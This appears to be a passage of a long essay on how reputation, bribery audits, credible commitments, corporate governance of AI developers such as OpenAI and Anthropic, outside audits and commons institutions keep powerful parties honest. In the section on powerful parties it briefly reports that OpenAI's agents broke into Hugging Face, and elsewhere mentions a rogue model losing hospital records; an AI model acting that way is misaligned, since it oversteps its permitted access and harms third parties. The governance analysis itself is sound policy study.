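Judging takes time, so someone has to pay for it. Kessinger and Plotkin consider a compulsory tax and ask how much people would rationally accept. The upper limit is the whole benefit of having a judge. If help costs the giver 1 and is worth 3 to the recipient, and the judge is wrong 5 per cent of the time, each person gains an average of 1.9 per round. A tax of 1.9 would leave them no better off than without a judge, so the actual tax has to be lower.

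Close communities would pay less tax to fund a central judge. Gossip already gives their members a shared view of each other, so the judge adds less, mainly by helping people from different groups deal with one another. The lower tax means a lower salary for the judge, which makes bribery easier. A strong community can therefore end up with a weak central institution because its members feel little need for one.

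People also have a reason to dodge the tax, so the judge audits people at random and gives evaders a bad reputation. Others then refuse to help the evaders. Refusing saves them money, so nobody has to pay to punish an evader. Kessinger and Plotkin prove that evaders who otherwise cooperate cannot spread if the chance of detection is greater than the tax as a share of the maximum. If the tax is 20 per cent of the maximum, an evader's chance of detection must be more than one in five in each round.

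The judge may also take bribes to give people good reputations. In the model, a judge caught taking a bribe loses the job and that round's salary, so the smallest bribe worth accepting equals the salary multiplied by the chance of being caught. With a salary of £50,000 and a 2 per cent chance of being caught, that bribe is £1,000.

How often someone must audit the judge depends on how much a cheat can afford to pay. With 1,000 people, one judge, a tax at 20 per cent of the maximum, and the figures used above for help and errors, an honest taxpayer ends up with 1.52 per round. A defector who buys a permanent good name receives 3, so comes out ahead unless the bribe is more than 1.48. The tax gives the judge a salary of 380, so the chance of catching a bribe must be about 0.4 per cent per round. If the tax falls to 2 per cent of the maximum, the salary falls to 38 and the required chance rises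 to about 3 per cent. These figures are calculated from the model rather than taken from Kessinger and Plotkin, but they do find that poorly funded institutions are cheap to corrupt and need much more auditing.

They also find a floor below which honesty cannot survive, however valuable cooperation is. The number of people multiplied by the audit chance has to exceed

1 + (1/G − 1) / t,

where G is how often cooperators receive a good name and t is the tax as a share of the maximum. In the example this comes to about 1.26, or an audit chance of 0.13 per cent.

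Splitting one judge's salary among ten judges would not raise the total cost of bribing them all, because each would cost a tenth as much to bribe. A cleverer cheat might bribe judges only after an audit catches them evading tax. Raising taxes deters that cheat if detection and audits are frequent enough, but otherwise it mainly burdens honest people and makes evasion more attractive.

### The law merchant

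In the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, merchants from much of Europe met at fairs in Champagne, in what is now north-eastern France. Many pairs of merchants traded once and might never meet again. In *The role of institutions in the revival of trade*, Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast (1990) modelled how a private judge without police could keep such strangers honest. They called the judge the law merchant, after the body of commercial custom of the same name.

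Before a deal, a trader can pay the judge to find out whether the other party has any unpaid judgments. Only someone who made this enquiry can bring a complaint if the deal goes wrong, which gives traders a reason to pay for one. The judge may award damages but cannot force anyone to pay. A trader who refuses to pay goes on the record, and future partners who ask about him will learn of it and stay away. Paying the damages is therefore worthwhile as long as future trade is worth more.

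This arrangement requires traders to share much less news than the Maghribi traders did by letter. A merchant from Florence can consult a single record instead of finding out what people in Flanders think of a cloth dealer. The judge could abuse that position, for example by demanding money from an honest trader to keep him off the record. Milgrom, North and Weingast argue that the prospect of losing future fees can restrain the judge.

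Edwards and Ogilvie, who also dispute Greif's account of the Maghribis, object on historical grounds that public institutions, rather than private judges, enforced contracts at the Champagne fairs. They attribute the fairs' success and decline largely to the rulers' policies. If they are right, Champagne does not show that a record of bad debts can replace the power to seize a debtor's goods.

The model still helps explain why a shared record is useful. A public court can keep one too, and a court that can seize goods will need to do so less often if future partners also avoid people who ignore its judgments. But it is risky to conclude from the Champagne fairs that publishing a verdict will make a powerful party comply, because the traders there seem to have had a ruler's officials behind them.

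### Can trust scale?

In *AI and Trust* (Schneier on Security, 2023), the security technologist Bruce Schneier lists morals, reputation, laws and security technologies as four sources of trust. Morals and reputation work between people who know each other, while laws and security technologies, such as locks and surveillance cameras, work between strangers. He argues that laws and security technologies "scale better" as societies become larger and more complex.

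In his example, you can ask a friend to take a parcel across town because you know how reliable she is, or you can hand it to the post office, where you know nobody but expect the rules and systems to get it delivered. A delivery company can do for millions of people what the friend does for you. Bank loans once depended on a personal relationship with a banker, but lenders now decide by algorithm, which gives most borrowers more places to apply.

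It is useful to distinguish laws and technologies from reputation, but they can also depend on it. Schneier also mentions Uber, whose drivers and passengers can feel safe because the company tracks both of them and each competes for a good rating from the other. These ratings are a form of reputation that the company collects and displays, so a stranger can read them in a second. If Lie-Panis and colleagues are right, laws depend on reputation too, since a police officer may refuse a bribe partly for fear of losing her good name. So laws and technologies may scale better both because they constrain people directly and because they extend the reach of reputation.

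Schneier accepts that this kind of trust has drawbacks. A system that handles millions of people has to follow rules and ignore most of the context, so any prejudice in the rules affects everyone. One reader replied that someone turned down by a lending algorithm no longer has anyone to appeal to. A banker who knew the applicant's family might have made an exception, although he might also have refused the loan because of who they were.

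He concludes that governments have to create the conditions for trustworthy AI by regulating the companies that build and control it. He also wants those companies to have fiduciary duties like those of doctors, lawyers and accountants, who must by law act in their clients' interests.

In *Scaling Trust and Other Fictions*, the legal scholar Julie Cohen objects to a proposal to make online platforms "information fiduciaries" for their users. She argues that doctors, lawyers and priests worked "on small scales and at human rhythms for a reason". Their duty depended on an encounter between two people who could understand each other's needs. A doctor asks what is wrong, sees the patient hesitate, and asks again. An automated system that sorts millions of people in real time has no such encounter, and a law imposing a duty of care will not create that encounter.

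Schneier can reply that accountants owe duties to clients they barely know, and that courts enforce those duties by checking conduct against professional standards. This works where a standard exists, but acting in each user's interests is much harder to define for a company with hundreds of millions of users, who may want opposite things. Cohen's objection is therefore strong against applying the doctor's duty unchanged, but weaker against audits, safety codes and liability, which never relied on a personal relationship.

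Cohen has not given up on large institutions, but she wants new ones. She criticises plans to revive older tools, such as breaking up monopolies or regulating platforms as utilities, because they were designed for other problems. She uses a series of novels by Malka Older to suggest what the new institutions would need. In the novels, a supposedly neutral body called Information guarantees the accuracy of what voters learn. To do so, it has to watch nearly everyone, and its opponents eventually establish themselves inside it. Cohen concludes that such a body must operate so that others can continually reconstruct and audit what it did.

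### What institutions cannot supply

A good design also needs people who will carry it out. In 1970, Italy set up regional governments with the same powers, procedures and budgets. The political scientist Robert Putnam and his colleagues tracked them for about two decades on 12 measures, including how promptly they passed budgets and how well they delivered health care. As Lie-Panis recounts, northern regions such as Emilia-Romagna responded quickly and were largely free of corruption, while Calabria, in the south, was slow and inefficient.

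The best predictor of a regional government's performance was how many people took part in choirs, sports clubs and civic associations. Participation in the 1890s even predicted performance between 1978 and 1985. Putnam attributed this to social capital, the networks and habits of mutual help that people build over a long history of doing things together. In terms of the trust game, people who expect to keep meeting each other have more reason to protect their reputations, so they behave as if they were more patient.

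A country can set up British-style courts and buy the wigs, the economist Deirdre McCloskey writes, but "if the judges are venal and the barristers have no professional pride", the rule of law will not improve. Lie-Panis and colleagues quote her with approval. Lie-Panis concludes that institutions can only amplify cooperation that already exists, and notes that they work best where people need them least.

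The Italian evidence is suggestive because the regions had the same rules, so the rules cannot explain the differences between them. But the regions also differed in wealth and much else. Lie-Panis and colleagues accept that poverty encourages corruption and that corruption causes poverty, which makes the effect of choirs hard to isolate. They also cite a comparison of 23 societies, in which people were more honest where institutions were better. This could be because honest people build good institutions or because good institutions teach people to be honest. The review *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* argues that formal safeguards grew out of informal networks and reputation, which fits the first explanation but does not rule out the second.

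The claim that institutions "cannot create cooperation" is therefore too strong. In the worked example above, nobody would do honest work without an institution, and with one, everyone with a patience of at least 0.53 does. But the institution needs an outside supply of people patient enough to make small contributions, and the row with only 20 per cent contributing shows how little it achieves without them. This suggests starting a new institution with tasks that require very little honesty and are easy for others to see. A town where officials regularly take bribes might do better to publish every building permit than to appoint a powerful anti-corruption chief, because people would then try to buy that office.

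### When the party to watch is the most powerful one

Lie-Panis and colleagues assume that actors cannot subvert the institution for their own gain and that all have equal wealth and power. They left cases where these assumptions fail for later research. Kessinger and Plotkin allow bribery but also assume that everyone starts equal. They suspect that rich people have more to gain by evading their share and more means to do so, and that inequality may therefore cause corruption.

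In the example with 1,000 people, a low audit rate was enough because the judge's salary came from everybody and the bribe came from one person of ordinary means. An inspector who can delay the release of an AI model might earn $200,000 a year and have a one in ten chance of being caught if she takes a bribe. By their formula, she would accept anything over $20,000. A developer that stood to lose $200 million from the delay could afford to pay that 10,000 times over. Even if she were certain to be caught, her price would rise only to $200,000. Prison and disgrace would raise it further, and many inspectors would refuse at any price. But the stakes are so unequal that penalties for the inspector cannot be the only safeguard. The company that offers the bribe must also risk losing something comparable to what it hoped to gain.

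A powerful party can also limit what its watchers see. Social leverage works only if the enforcers' work is easier to observe than the conduct they police. Villagers could reasonably hope to notice a lazy or unfair detective. Outsiders have a much harder time noticing that a safety evaluator has missed something in a company's internal systems, because they cannot inspect those systems themselves. For example, readers of METR and Redwood Research's report on OpenAI can judge what the two groups found, but have little way to judge what they missed.

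The trust game also assumes that people can refuse to trust the other player. Schneier points out that people sometimes have to rely on the powerful, as with the only police force in town or a company without real competitors. Someone whom everybody has to trust gains nothing from a good reputation. Customers of a frontier developer can still move to a rival, so the developer has some reason to protect its reputation. But OpenAI's agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, which could not have prevented the attack by cancelling a subscription. People who are harmed without being customers can't put pressure on the developer by leaving, so they have to rely on customers, investors or governments to act for them.

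Finally, a strong party can use the institution against its own critics. Lie-Panis gives an example from the early United States, whose constitution divides power so that each branch can resist the others. In 1798 a Congress controlled by the Federalist Party made it a crime to criticise the government. Federalist prosecutors then jailed newspaper editors and a congressman for opposing the president, John Adams. The courts and the legislature helped to carry out the abuse they could have checked.

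Two years later Adams lost the election to Thomas Jefferson. Federalists in the House tried to use a technicality to keep Jefferson from office, and Republican governors prepared their militias, but Adams left peacefully. Lie-Panis argues that the system survived because leaders chose restraint, and that no constitution can cover every situation in which leaders might choose otherwise. An institution is more secure if its most powerful members have committed themselves in advance, in such a way that they would lose something by changing their minds.

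## How decision-makers are bound to their promises

A credible commitment is a promise that the promiser could not break without being seen and paying for it. A builder who promises to finish a kitchen by Christmas might leave £2,000 with a solicitor, who will give it to the customer if the job runs late. The customer can then rely on the builder even if she has doubts about his character. Four questions help to judge how firm such a promise is:

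- Who can see a breach? The customer can, because she will have no sink.
- Who can punish it? The solicitor can, because he already holds the money.
- Who can change the rule? The builder and the customer have to agree on a new date.
- Who pays for keeping the promise? The builder does, if he falls behind and has to hire extra workers.

The penalty for breaking a promise has to exceed the cost of keeping it. If the extra workers cost £1,500, the builder will hire them to save his £2,000 deposit. If they cost £3,000, he will do better to lose the deposit, and the kitchen won't be ready by Christmas. A company can promise to pause AI development at little cost, but keeping that promise when it falls due may cost billions.

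### England after 1688

English kings of the early seventeenth century had trouble borrowing because nobody could make them repay. In 1617 James I borrowed almost £100,000 in London for one year at 10 per cent. He paid the first year's interest, but the lenders did not get their principal back until 1628. He also offered the title of baronet for £1,095 and promised to sell only a fixed number. He then sold more, and by 1622 the price had fallen to £220.

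A king had some reason to keep his word, since he might want to borrow again. But North and Weingast (1989) argue in *Constitutions and Commitment* that this was not enough in wartime, when a king who might lose his throne within the year cared little about what lenders would think of him ten years later. In terms of the trust game, war made him impatient. A king could also cheat one group of lenders with less risk once he had found another. Edward I confiscated the wealth of England's Jews in the late thirteenth century, after Italian merchants had begun to operate on a larger scale.

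Lenders had little legal protection. The Stuart kings paid the judges and dismissed several who ruled against them, and a royal court called the Star Chamber could reverse judgments against the Crown. Parliament abolished the Star Chamber in 1641, but after the monarchy returned in 1660, the Crown found another way to escape control, rewriting the charters of towns that elected members of Parliament. In the mid-1680s, the rechartered towns elected 104 members, only one of them from the opposition party, the Whigs.

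James II then turned on his own supporters too, and in 1688 they joined the Whigs to remove him. Parliament gave the throne to William and Mary on new terms. Only Parliament could raise taxes, and it gained the right to veto spending and audit the accounts. The king needed its consent to change the terms of a loan, and he could no longer dismiss judges at will. In return, Parliament voted him enough money to run the government and fight France, which removed much of the temptation to cheat.

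Parliament also protected lenders by setting aside a specific new tax to pay the interest on each long-term loan. In 1694 the subscribers to one large loan formed the Bank of England, which handled the government's loan accounts. If the government had stopped paying interest, the Bank would have had to stop its own payments, cutting the king off from new money.

These changes improved the answer to each of the four questions. Parliament could see from the accounts whether the king had broken his promise. It could punish a breach by withholding taxes or, as a last resort, by removing the king, as the Crown's opponents had already done twice. The king could not change the rules alone, and taxpayers covered the cost of keeping the promise.

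Parliament might have cheated the lenders itself, but North and Weingast argue that it had little opportunity, because only the Crown could propose spending and independent courts could rule against both. Parliament also represented wealthy people, the sort who lent to governments. Poorer people paid the excise duties that funded many of the loans, but they had no comparable protection under the new rules, which worked best for those who held the veto.

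North and Weingast's main evidence is how much the government could borrow, and at what price:

| Year | Government debt | Interest on new loans |
|---|---|---|
| 1688 | about £1 million | 6 to 30 per cent, short-term only |
| 1693 | – | 14 per cent |
| 1697 | £16.7 million | 6.3 per cent |
| 1720–21 | £54 million | 5 per cent |
| 1730–31 | £51.4 million | 3 per cent |

Later economic historians doubt that the new constitution deserves so much credit. Gregory Clark, in *The Political Foundations of Modern Economic Growth* (1996), found no break around 1688 in returns on private land and rents from 1540 onwards, which suggests that private property was already fairly safe. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh, in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt* (2006), found that the interest rates the government paid stayed high and unstable for four decades after the revolution,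 partly because of wars, and moved with Dutch rates. David Stasavage, in *Partisan Politics and Public Debt* (2007), linked cheaper borrowing to periods when the Whigs, the party closest to the lenders, held power.

These findings seriously weaken the claim that the new rules quickly made borrowing cheap. They are less damaging to the claim that the rules made large loans possible, because the government borrowed almost £16 million in nine years when it no longer forced anyone to lend. But lenders apparently needed a generation of good behaviour before they accepted 3 per cent interest. If Stasavage is right, they also cared who was in power, regardless of the rules.

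### Who should control an AI company?

A company's promises, like the king's, are hard to trust if the people who make them can also release themselves from them. In *Ideal governance (for companies, countries and more)*, Holden Karnofsky considers an AI company that could end up with a normal commercial product or change the world forever, and finds that none of the usual ways of controlling a company suits it.

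In an ordinary corporation, shareholders have one vote per share and elect a board of directors, which appoints the chief executive. This structure would leave decisions that affect everyone to investors. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so its board answers to nobody, and a bare majority of directors can do anything. Karnofsky describes such boards as a somewhat random assortment of donors and advisers who often don't know enough about what is going on to act when they should. A nonprofit also has trouble raising money because it can't offer investors control. Some technology founders keep enough shares to outvote everyone else permanently, which Karnofsky calls essentially a dictatorship.

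The company could instead act like a government and give everyone in the world a vote. Karnofsky thinks this would work badly for a small company while few people know about or understand its work. The company could start with a simpler structure and change it later, but any change has to follow the existing rules and becomes harder as more people gain a stake. He had spoken to the heads of more than three organisations with this problem, and mostly saw them adopt a common structure, make a few changes and hope to sort out the rest later.

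He knew of little research that could help them. Researchers have since run some experiments, though not with real companies. In *Democracy-in-Silico*, Srinivasan and Patapati (2025) had 17 AI agents play citizens and politicians. An index of power-seeking language fell from 1.85 to 0.45 when they added a charter and a mediator, but they made few runs, and role-playing software is weak evidence about human boards.

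### OpenAI's nonprofit board

In 2023 OpenAI, the company that made ChatGPT, was controlled by a nonprofit board whose directors had a duty to put its mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity ahead of investors' profits. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Altman returned in less than a week, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

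OpenAI's board had full legal authority to dismiss Altman, and nobody changed the rules that week. But the directors could not use that authority without risking the company, because its value lay largely in employees who could leave. Those employees also had money at stake, since OpenAI was arranging a sale of their shares. The directors told the public very little about what Altman had done, so outsiders could not judge whether there had been a breach.

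In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. OpenAI's nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26 per cent of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the plan and obtained conditions, including that a safety committee of the Foundation could halt the release of a model.

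This gave someone outside OpenAI a way to punish a breach. An attorney general can go to court, and OpenAI's staff can't stop her by threatening to resign. The Foundation looked less independent, because at first nearly all its directors also sat on the board of the company they were supposed to supervise.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic combined founder control with a board that appoints itself. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial interest in the company and together hold one special share. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, this share generally lets the Trust elect and remove a majority of the directors. The seven founders jointly hold another special share, which carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors.

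Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the Trust elects only three of the board's seven directors by itself and shareholders elect another three. The Trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. Anthropic used an exemption from stock exchange rules to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). She is one of the founders and the chief executive's sister. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) counts four seats as the Trust's, but if the trustees and founders ever fell out, the deciding fourth seat could depend on the founders' consent.

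The trustees choose their own successors, but who can change the Trust is less clear because the agreement that governs it is not public. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) has good reason to call the Trust opaque. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026), nobody could convert the Trust's share into an ordinary one before the listing without the trustees' consent. But loops presumes that the unpublished agreement lets some large majority of shareholders dissolve the Trust. Anthropic said in 2023 that large enough majorities of stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' agreement. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the 2026 filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. If he is right, they could together remove the check that the Trust exists to place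 on them.

The Trust also has limited means of punishing a breach. It cannot dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, and would have to act through the directors it elects. Those directors might then face the kind of opposition OpenAI's board faced in 2023, and their position would be harder because the founders hold most of the other votes. Outsiders can do even less. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce its public purpose. A patient whose hospital lost its records to a rogue model could not bring that case without owning about $2 million of Anthropic stock.

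Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, but public shareholders cannot outvote the Trust or the founders. Anthropic had warned shareholders that its decisions may conflict with its financial interests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Shareholders' lack of control makes it easier for Anthropic to choose caution when caution would cost it money, but it also means they can do little if the founders act recklessly. Once most of the founders have left, their special share will disappear and the Trust will matter more.

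Anthropic is bound much more firmly to its suppliers. The Tech Portal reports that it has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. A supplier can go to court if Anthropic does not pay, but no one has a similar contract obliging it to be careful. Anthropic had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments even before the listing, so it can afford a delay of some months, but a delay of several years would be harder to afford.

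Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Head Topics that the real test will come when public benefit becomes costly. The Trust's design is somewhat reassuring because the trustees gain nothing personally from a faster release. But they elect one another and answer to nobody else, a weakness Karnofsky also saw in nonprofit boards. Parliament could restrain William because it controlled his money and represented his lenders, whereas the Trust controls no money and the people Anthropic's models might harm have no vote in choosing its trustees.

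### The promise to pause

Anthropic made its best-known promise in a document it wrote and could rewrite. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, required stronger safeguards for more capable models. Anthropic promised that if a model became too dangerous for the available safeguards, it would pause until it had better ones. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

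Anthropic changed the policy openly, which is better than quietly ignoring it. But people outside the company who had relied on the pledge had no say, because Anthropic's own board had the power to approve changes. An engineer might have turned down another job because of the pledge, or a legislator might have thought a law unnecessary. The pledge was valuable because competition gives developers a motive to continue when they should stop, and Anthropic dropped it for the same reason.

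In a new promise on the day of the listing, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would pace its training and releases for as long as it took to be confident that its systems were safe, and would "not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Mowshowitz, however, reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators even if other companies do not, but will slow down only if the whole industry does, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it does not use AI to speed up AI research.

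The training delay he announced eleven days later suggests that his words had some effect, but they are still hard to enforce because he set no date or test. If Anthropic resumed training after a week, nobody could prove it had broken the promise. A promise to wait 60 days would be cruder, but anyone with access to the company's computers could check it.

### Checks from outside

In September 2026 Amodei promised to let third-party evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Later that month Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The companies signed voluntarily, and no court can enforce the accord. The table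 compares these arrangements with a company's own policy and with checks backed by law.

| Arrangement | Who can see a breach | Who can punish it | Who can change the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's own policy | Mostly its staff | Staff, customers and investors, by leaving | The company |
| Embedded evaluators | The evaluators | Nobody directly | The company that admits them |
| White House accord | An auditor and a board committee | Nobody in law | The signatories, by withdrawing |
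| Audits required by law | The auditor, and anyone entitled to the report | The state, if the law includes penalties | Legislators |
| European Union's AI Act | The European Commission, which can demand information | The Commission, by fines or by restricting a model | EU legislators |

Embedded evaluators help most by detecting breaches. They can examine unreleased models and records of failed tests, which outsiders normally hear about months later, if at all. They can't stop a training run, so their influence depends on what they may publish and what happens if the company asks them to leave. Their work is of little use to the public if the company must approve every report. Being free to announce that they have lost access gives the company a reason to keep them.

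A legal duty to undergo audits, the subject of Illinois's SB 315, means the company no longer decides whether to admit an outside auditor, but it does not guarantee that the auditor will be strict. A developer that picks and pays its own auditor can replace one who finds too many problems. California legislators have proposed a public register of AI auditors, which could help if it recorded complaints against them. The auditor would still depend on the developer for next year's fee unless a regulator appointed the auditor.

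The European Union has the clearest power to punish. Under its AI Act, the Commission can fine the maker of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the preceding year, or €15 million if that is higher. The Act set this power to begin in August 2026. Because the limit depends on the previous year's turnover, it lags behind a company that is growing fast. Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025, so a fine in 2026 could not have exceeded about $138 million, which is less than its average daily revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A fine in 2027 could be around $1 billion or more, because its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 reached $33 billion.

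A developer might decide that releasing a model ahead of a rival is worth even a $1 billion fine, the same calculation the builder made when he gave up his deposit. The Commission's power to restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market is therefore likely to matter more than the fine, because the loss grows with every month of missed sales. But a developer can train a model elsewhere and use it internally for months before offering it in Europe, and much of the danger may come at that stage.

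### The defence of flexible promises

Karnofsky argues that a careful company should keep racing. He joined Anthropic in 2025 and is married to its president, so he has a large financial interest in its success. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, he says that not every developer secretly wants to slow down, because many do not believe in the risks or do not mind them. He thinks these developers would be delighted if Anthropic withdrew and would find it easier to recruit. He expects progress would slow only slightly even if everyone who shares his worries stayed away from AI companies.

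If he is right, a rigid promise to pause could make the world less safe. Suppose a careful developer and a rival each have an even chance of being the first to build a dangerous system. The careful developer's system has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster and the rival's has a 15 per cent chance, so the overall risk is 10 per cent. A pause would cut the careful developer's risk to 2 per cent but might let the rival get there first. The pause lowers the overall risk only if the careful developer keeps at least a 38 per cent chance of being first. If the rival's risk is 8 per cent instead of 15, a 25 per cent chance is enough.

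These figures are invented, but they show that the defence is strong if a pause would lose most of the lead and the rival is much more careless, and weak if the delay is only a few weeks or the rival is about as careful. Karnofsky was talking mainly about leaving the race altogether, which is a far bigger step than a pause.

Events since the interview only partly support Karnofsky. OpenAI complained that pausing hurt its competitive position, which fits his account, but its pauses also show that at least one leading competitor was willing to slow down in some circumstances. Karnofsky also accepts that no company can bring the risk down to a low level by itself. He thinks that doing so requires government rules that apply to everyone.

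Any developer can use the defence, and better estimates would not solve that problem. If each developer sincerely believes that its rivals are more careless and carries on for that reason, none of them ever pauses. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy makes an exception for a company without a significant lead, which in a close race could apply to every developer.

A promise can allow exceptions and still be credible if someone other than the promiser decides when they apply. A building contract may give the builder extra time after a storm if an independent surveyor confirms that the storm caused the delay. A developer could promise to pause unless outside evaluators confirmed that a less careful rival was close behind, or make its pledge conditional on rivals signing too. Amodei's promise on the day of the listing left Anthropic to decide when an exception applied.

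## How shared goods have been paid for and policed

A developer that pauses alone loses sales while its rivals carry on. Farmers, landowners and shipowners have faced versions of this problem for centuries, because each could leave the others to look after the pasture, dike or lighthouse that all of them relied on. Some of their solutions lasted for hundreds of years. The solutions differ in who pays, who keeps watch, who makes the rules and how disputes are settled.

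### Cows in Törbel

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990) studied communities that had managed a common-pool resource for more than a century under rules they made and enforced themselves. One was Törbel, a Swiss mountain village of about 600 people. Its families own their fields and gardens but share the forests and the high pastures where cows graze in summer. Each family has a reason to send too many cows, because an extra cow brings its owner more cheese while everyone's cows lose a little grass.

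In 1483 the residents of the village of Törbel signed articles setting up an association to regulate the shared land. An outsider who bought a field there got no grazing rights with it, and the existing members decided whether to admit him. A 1517 regulation barred anyone from sending more cows up the mountain than he could feed through the winter. The anthropologist Robert Netting found the village still enforcing this rule in the 1970s.

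The limit on how many cows a family can send is easy to check. Herdsmen look after all the cows together and count them straight away, because each family's share of the cheese at the end of the summer depends on how many cows it sent. A family that hid a cow would lose that cow's share. A local official can fine anyone who exceeds the limit, and he keeps half the fine.

The cattle owners pay for the upkeep of paths and corrals in labour or fees, usually in proportion to the cows they send. They meet every year to discuss the rules and elect officials, who fine people for misuse. The villagers also share timber. A forester marks the trees, and teams of households cut them and stack the logs in roughly equal piles. A lottery then assigns the piles to households, so nobody gains by making one pile bigger.

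### Water in Valencia

Farms around Valencia, in eastern Spain, get little rain and depend on canals from the River Turia. Farmers there have a reason to steal water, because one illegal watering in a dry season could save a whole crop.

When water is low, as it usually is, farmers take it in a fixed order from the top of the canal to the bottom. Each may use as much as his crops need, provided he wastes none. If he isn't ready when the water reaches him, he has to wait for the next round. So as his turn approaches, he tends the fields near the canal, where he can easily see whether the farmer ahead is taking too long. In a severe drought, officials give priority to the crops that need water most.

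The farmers on each canal elect a chief official, the syndic, who must farm land on that canal himself, and they pay for guards called ditch-riders. The syndics of seven canals meet on Thursday mornings outside the cathedral as a court, the Water Tribunal. No lawyers take part, and other farmers come to watch. The syndic whose canal is involved steps aside, and the others decide the case immediately under that canal's rules.

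Records of fines survive from Castellón, a nearby district with a similar system, where officials imposed 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Guards brought about two-thirds of the cases and farmers the rest. Around 200 cases a year involved taking water illegally. Ostrom estimates that about 1,000 households each had 25 chances a year to steal water, which gives a recorded theft rate of 0.8 per cent. Even if the guards missed three thefts for every one they caught, the rate would be only about 3 per cent.

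This estimate makes the farmers look somewhat more honest than they were, since it counts every turn as a temptation, even when a farmer already had enough water. But the fines were usually only a few pennies, so fear of paying them cannot explain why theft was rare. Ostrom's explanation is that most people will keep a rule if they are confident that others are keeping it too. About a third of the farmers in Castellón had a run-in with a guard in any one year, so everyone regularly heard that guards were checking. A small fine was enough to embarrass a farmer who had given in once, while a large one might have turned him against the whole system.

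### Ostrom's eight principles

The rules in these places differed too much for any one rule to explain why the systems lasted. Valencia's farmers, for example, take as much water as they need, while those in drier Murcia each get water for a fixed length of time. Ostrom looked instead for features the successful systems shared and proposed eight "design principles", the last of which applies to larger systems.

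| Principle | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | Keeps outsiders from taking what members have worked for | A new landowner in Törbel has no automatic grazing rights |
| Rules that suit local conditions and match costs to benefits | Makes the rules workable and the dues fair | Owners of more cows do more of the upkeep |
| A say for users in changing the rules | Lets people who know the resource correct mistakes | Törbel's annual meeting |
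| Monitors who are users or answer to them | Shows users whether others comply, and lets them dismiss a lazy guard | Valencia's ditch-riders |
| Penalties that start small and grow | Deters repeated offences without alienating someone who slips once | Castellón's fines of a few pennies |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Settles what counts as a breach before resentment builds up | The Water Tribunal |
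| Freedom from outside interference | Stops a rule-breaker from getting a higher authority to overturn the rules | Swiss authorities accept the pasture associations |
| Several layers of organisation | Deals with each problem at the level where it arises | Each canal manages its own turns, and the syndics together declare a shortage |

Ostrom chose these cases because they had lasted, so some of the features they share may have had little to do with their success. She also examined systems that failed, but she calls her list of principles speculative and does not claim that every one is necessary. The successful groups had other advantages. Their members did not differ greatly in wealth or skills, and they were patient, in the trust game's sense, because they expected their grandchildren to farm the same land.

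### Dutch water boards

A dike is a public good because it protects everyone behind it equally, whether or not they helped build it, and isn't used up the way grass in a pasture is. It is also unusually vulnerable to a single failure, since a gap in one farmer's stretch can flood the whole district.

Landholders in the low-lying Netherlands began to organise water boards in the Middle Ages. In many districts each landholder had to maintain a particular stretch of dike, and those with more land had more to maintain. An official called the dike reeve inspected the dikes with a panel of local landholders, who also judged disputes. If they found a stretch in bad repair, they could have someone else mend it and charge the owner far more than the work had cost. By custom, a landholder who could no longer keep up his stretch could plant his spade in the dike and leave, and whoever pulled it out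 took over his land and his duty to maintain the dike.

Over time, the boards replaced most of this labour with taxes and paid workers. They also tied voting to land, on the principle that people with an interest should pay and get a say in return. Voters had good reason to keep the dikes sound, because voting for a low tax risked their own fields. But farm labourers without land had no vote, even though they could drown as easily as their employers. Today's 21 water boards still levy their own taxes. Residents elect most of the members, though farmers and nature organisations keep a few reserved seats.

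### English lighthouses

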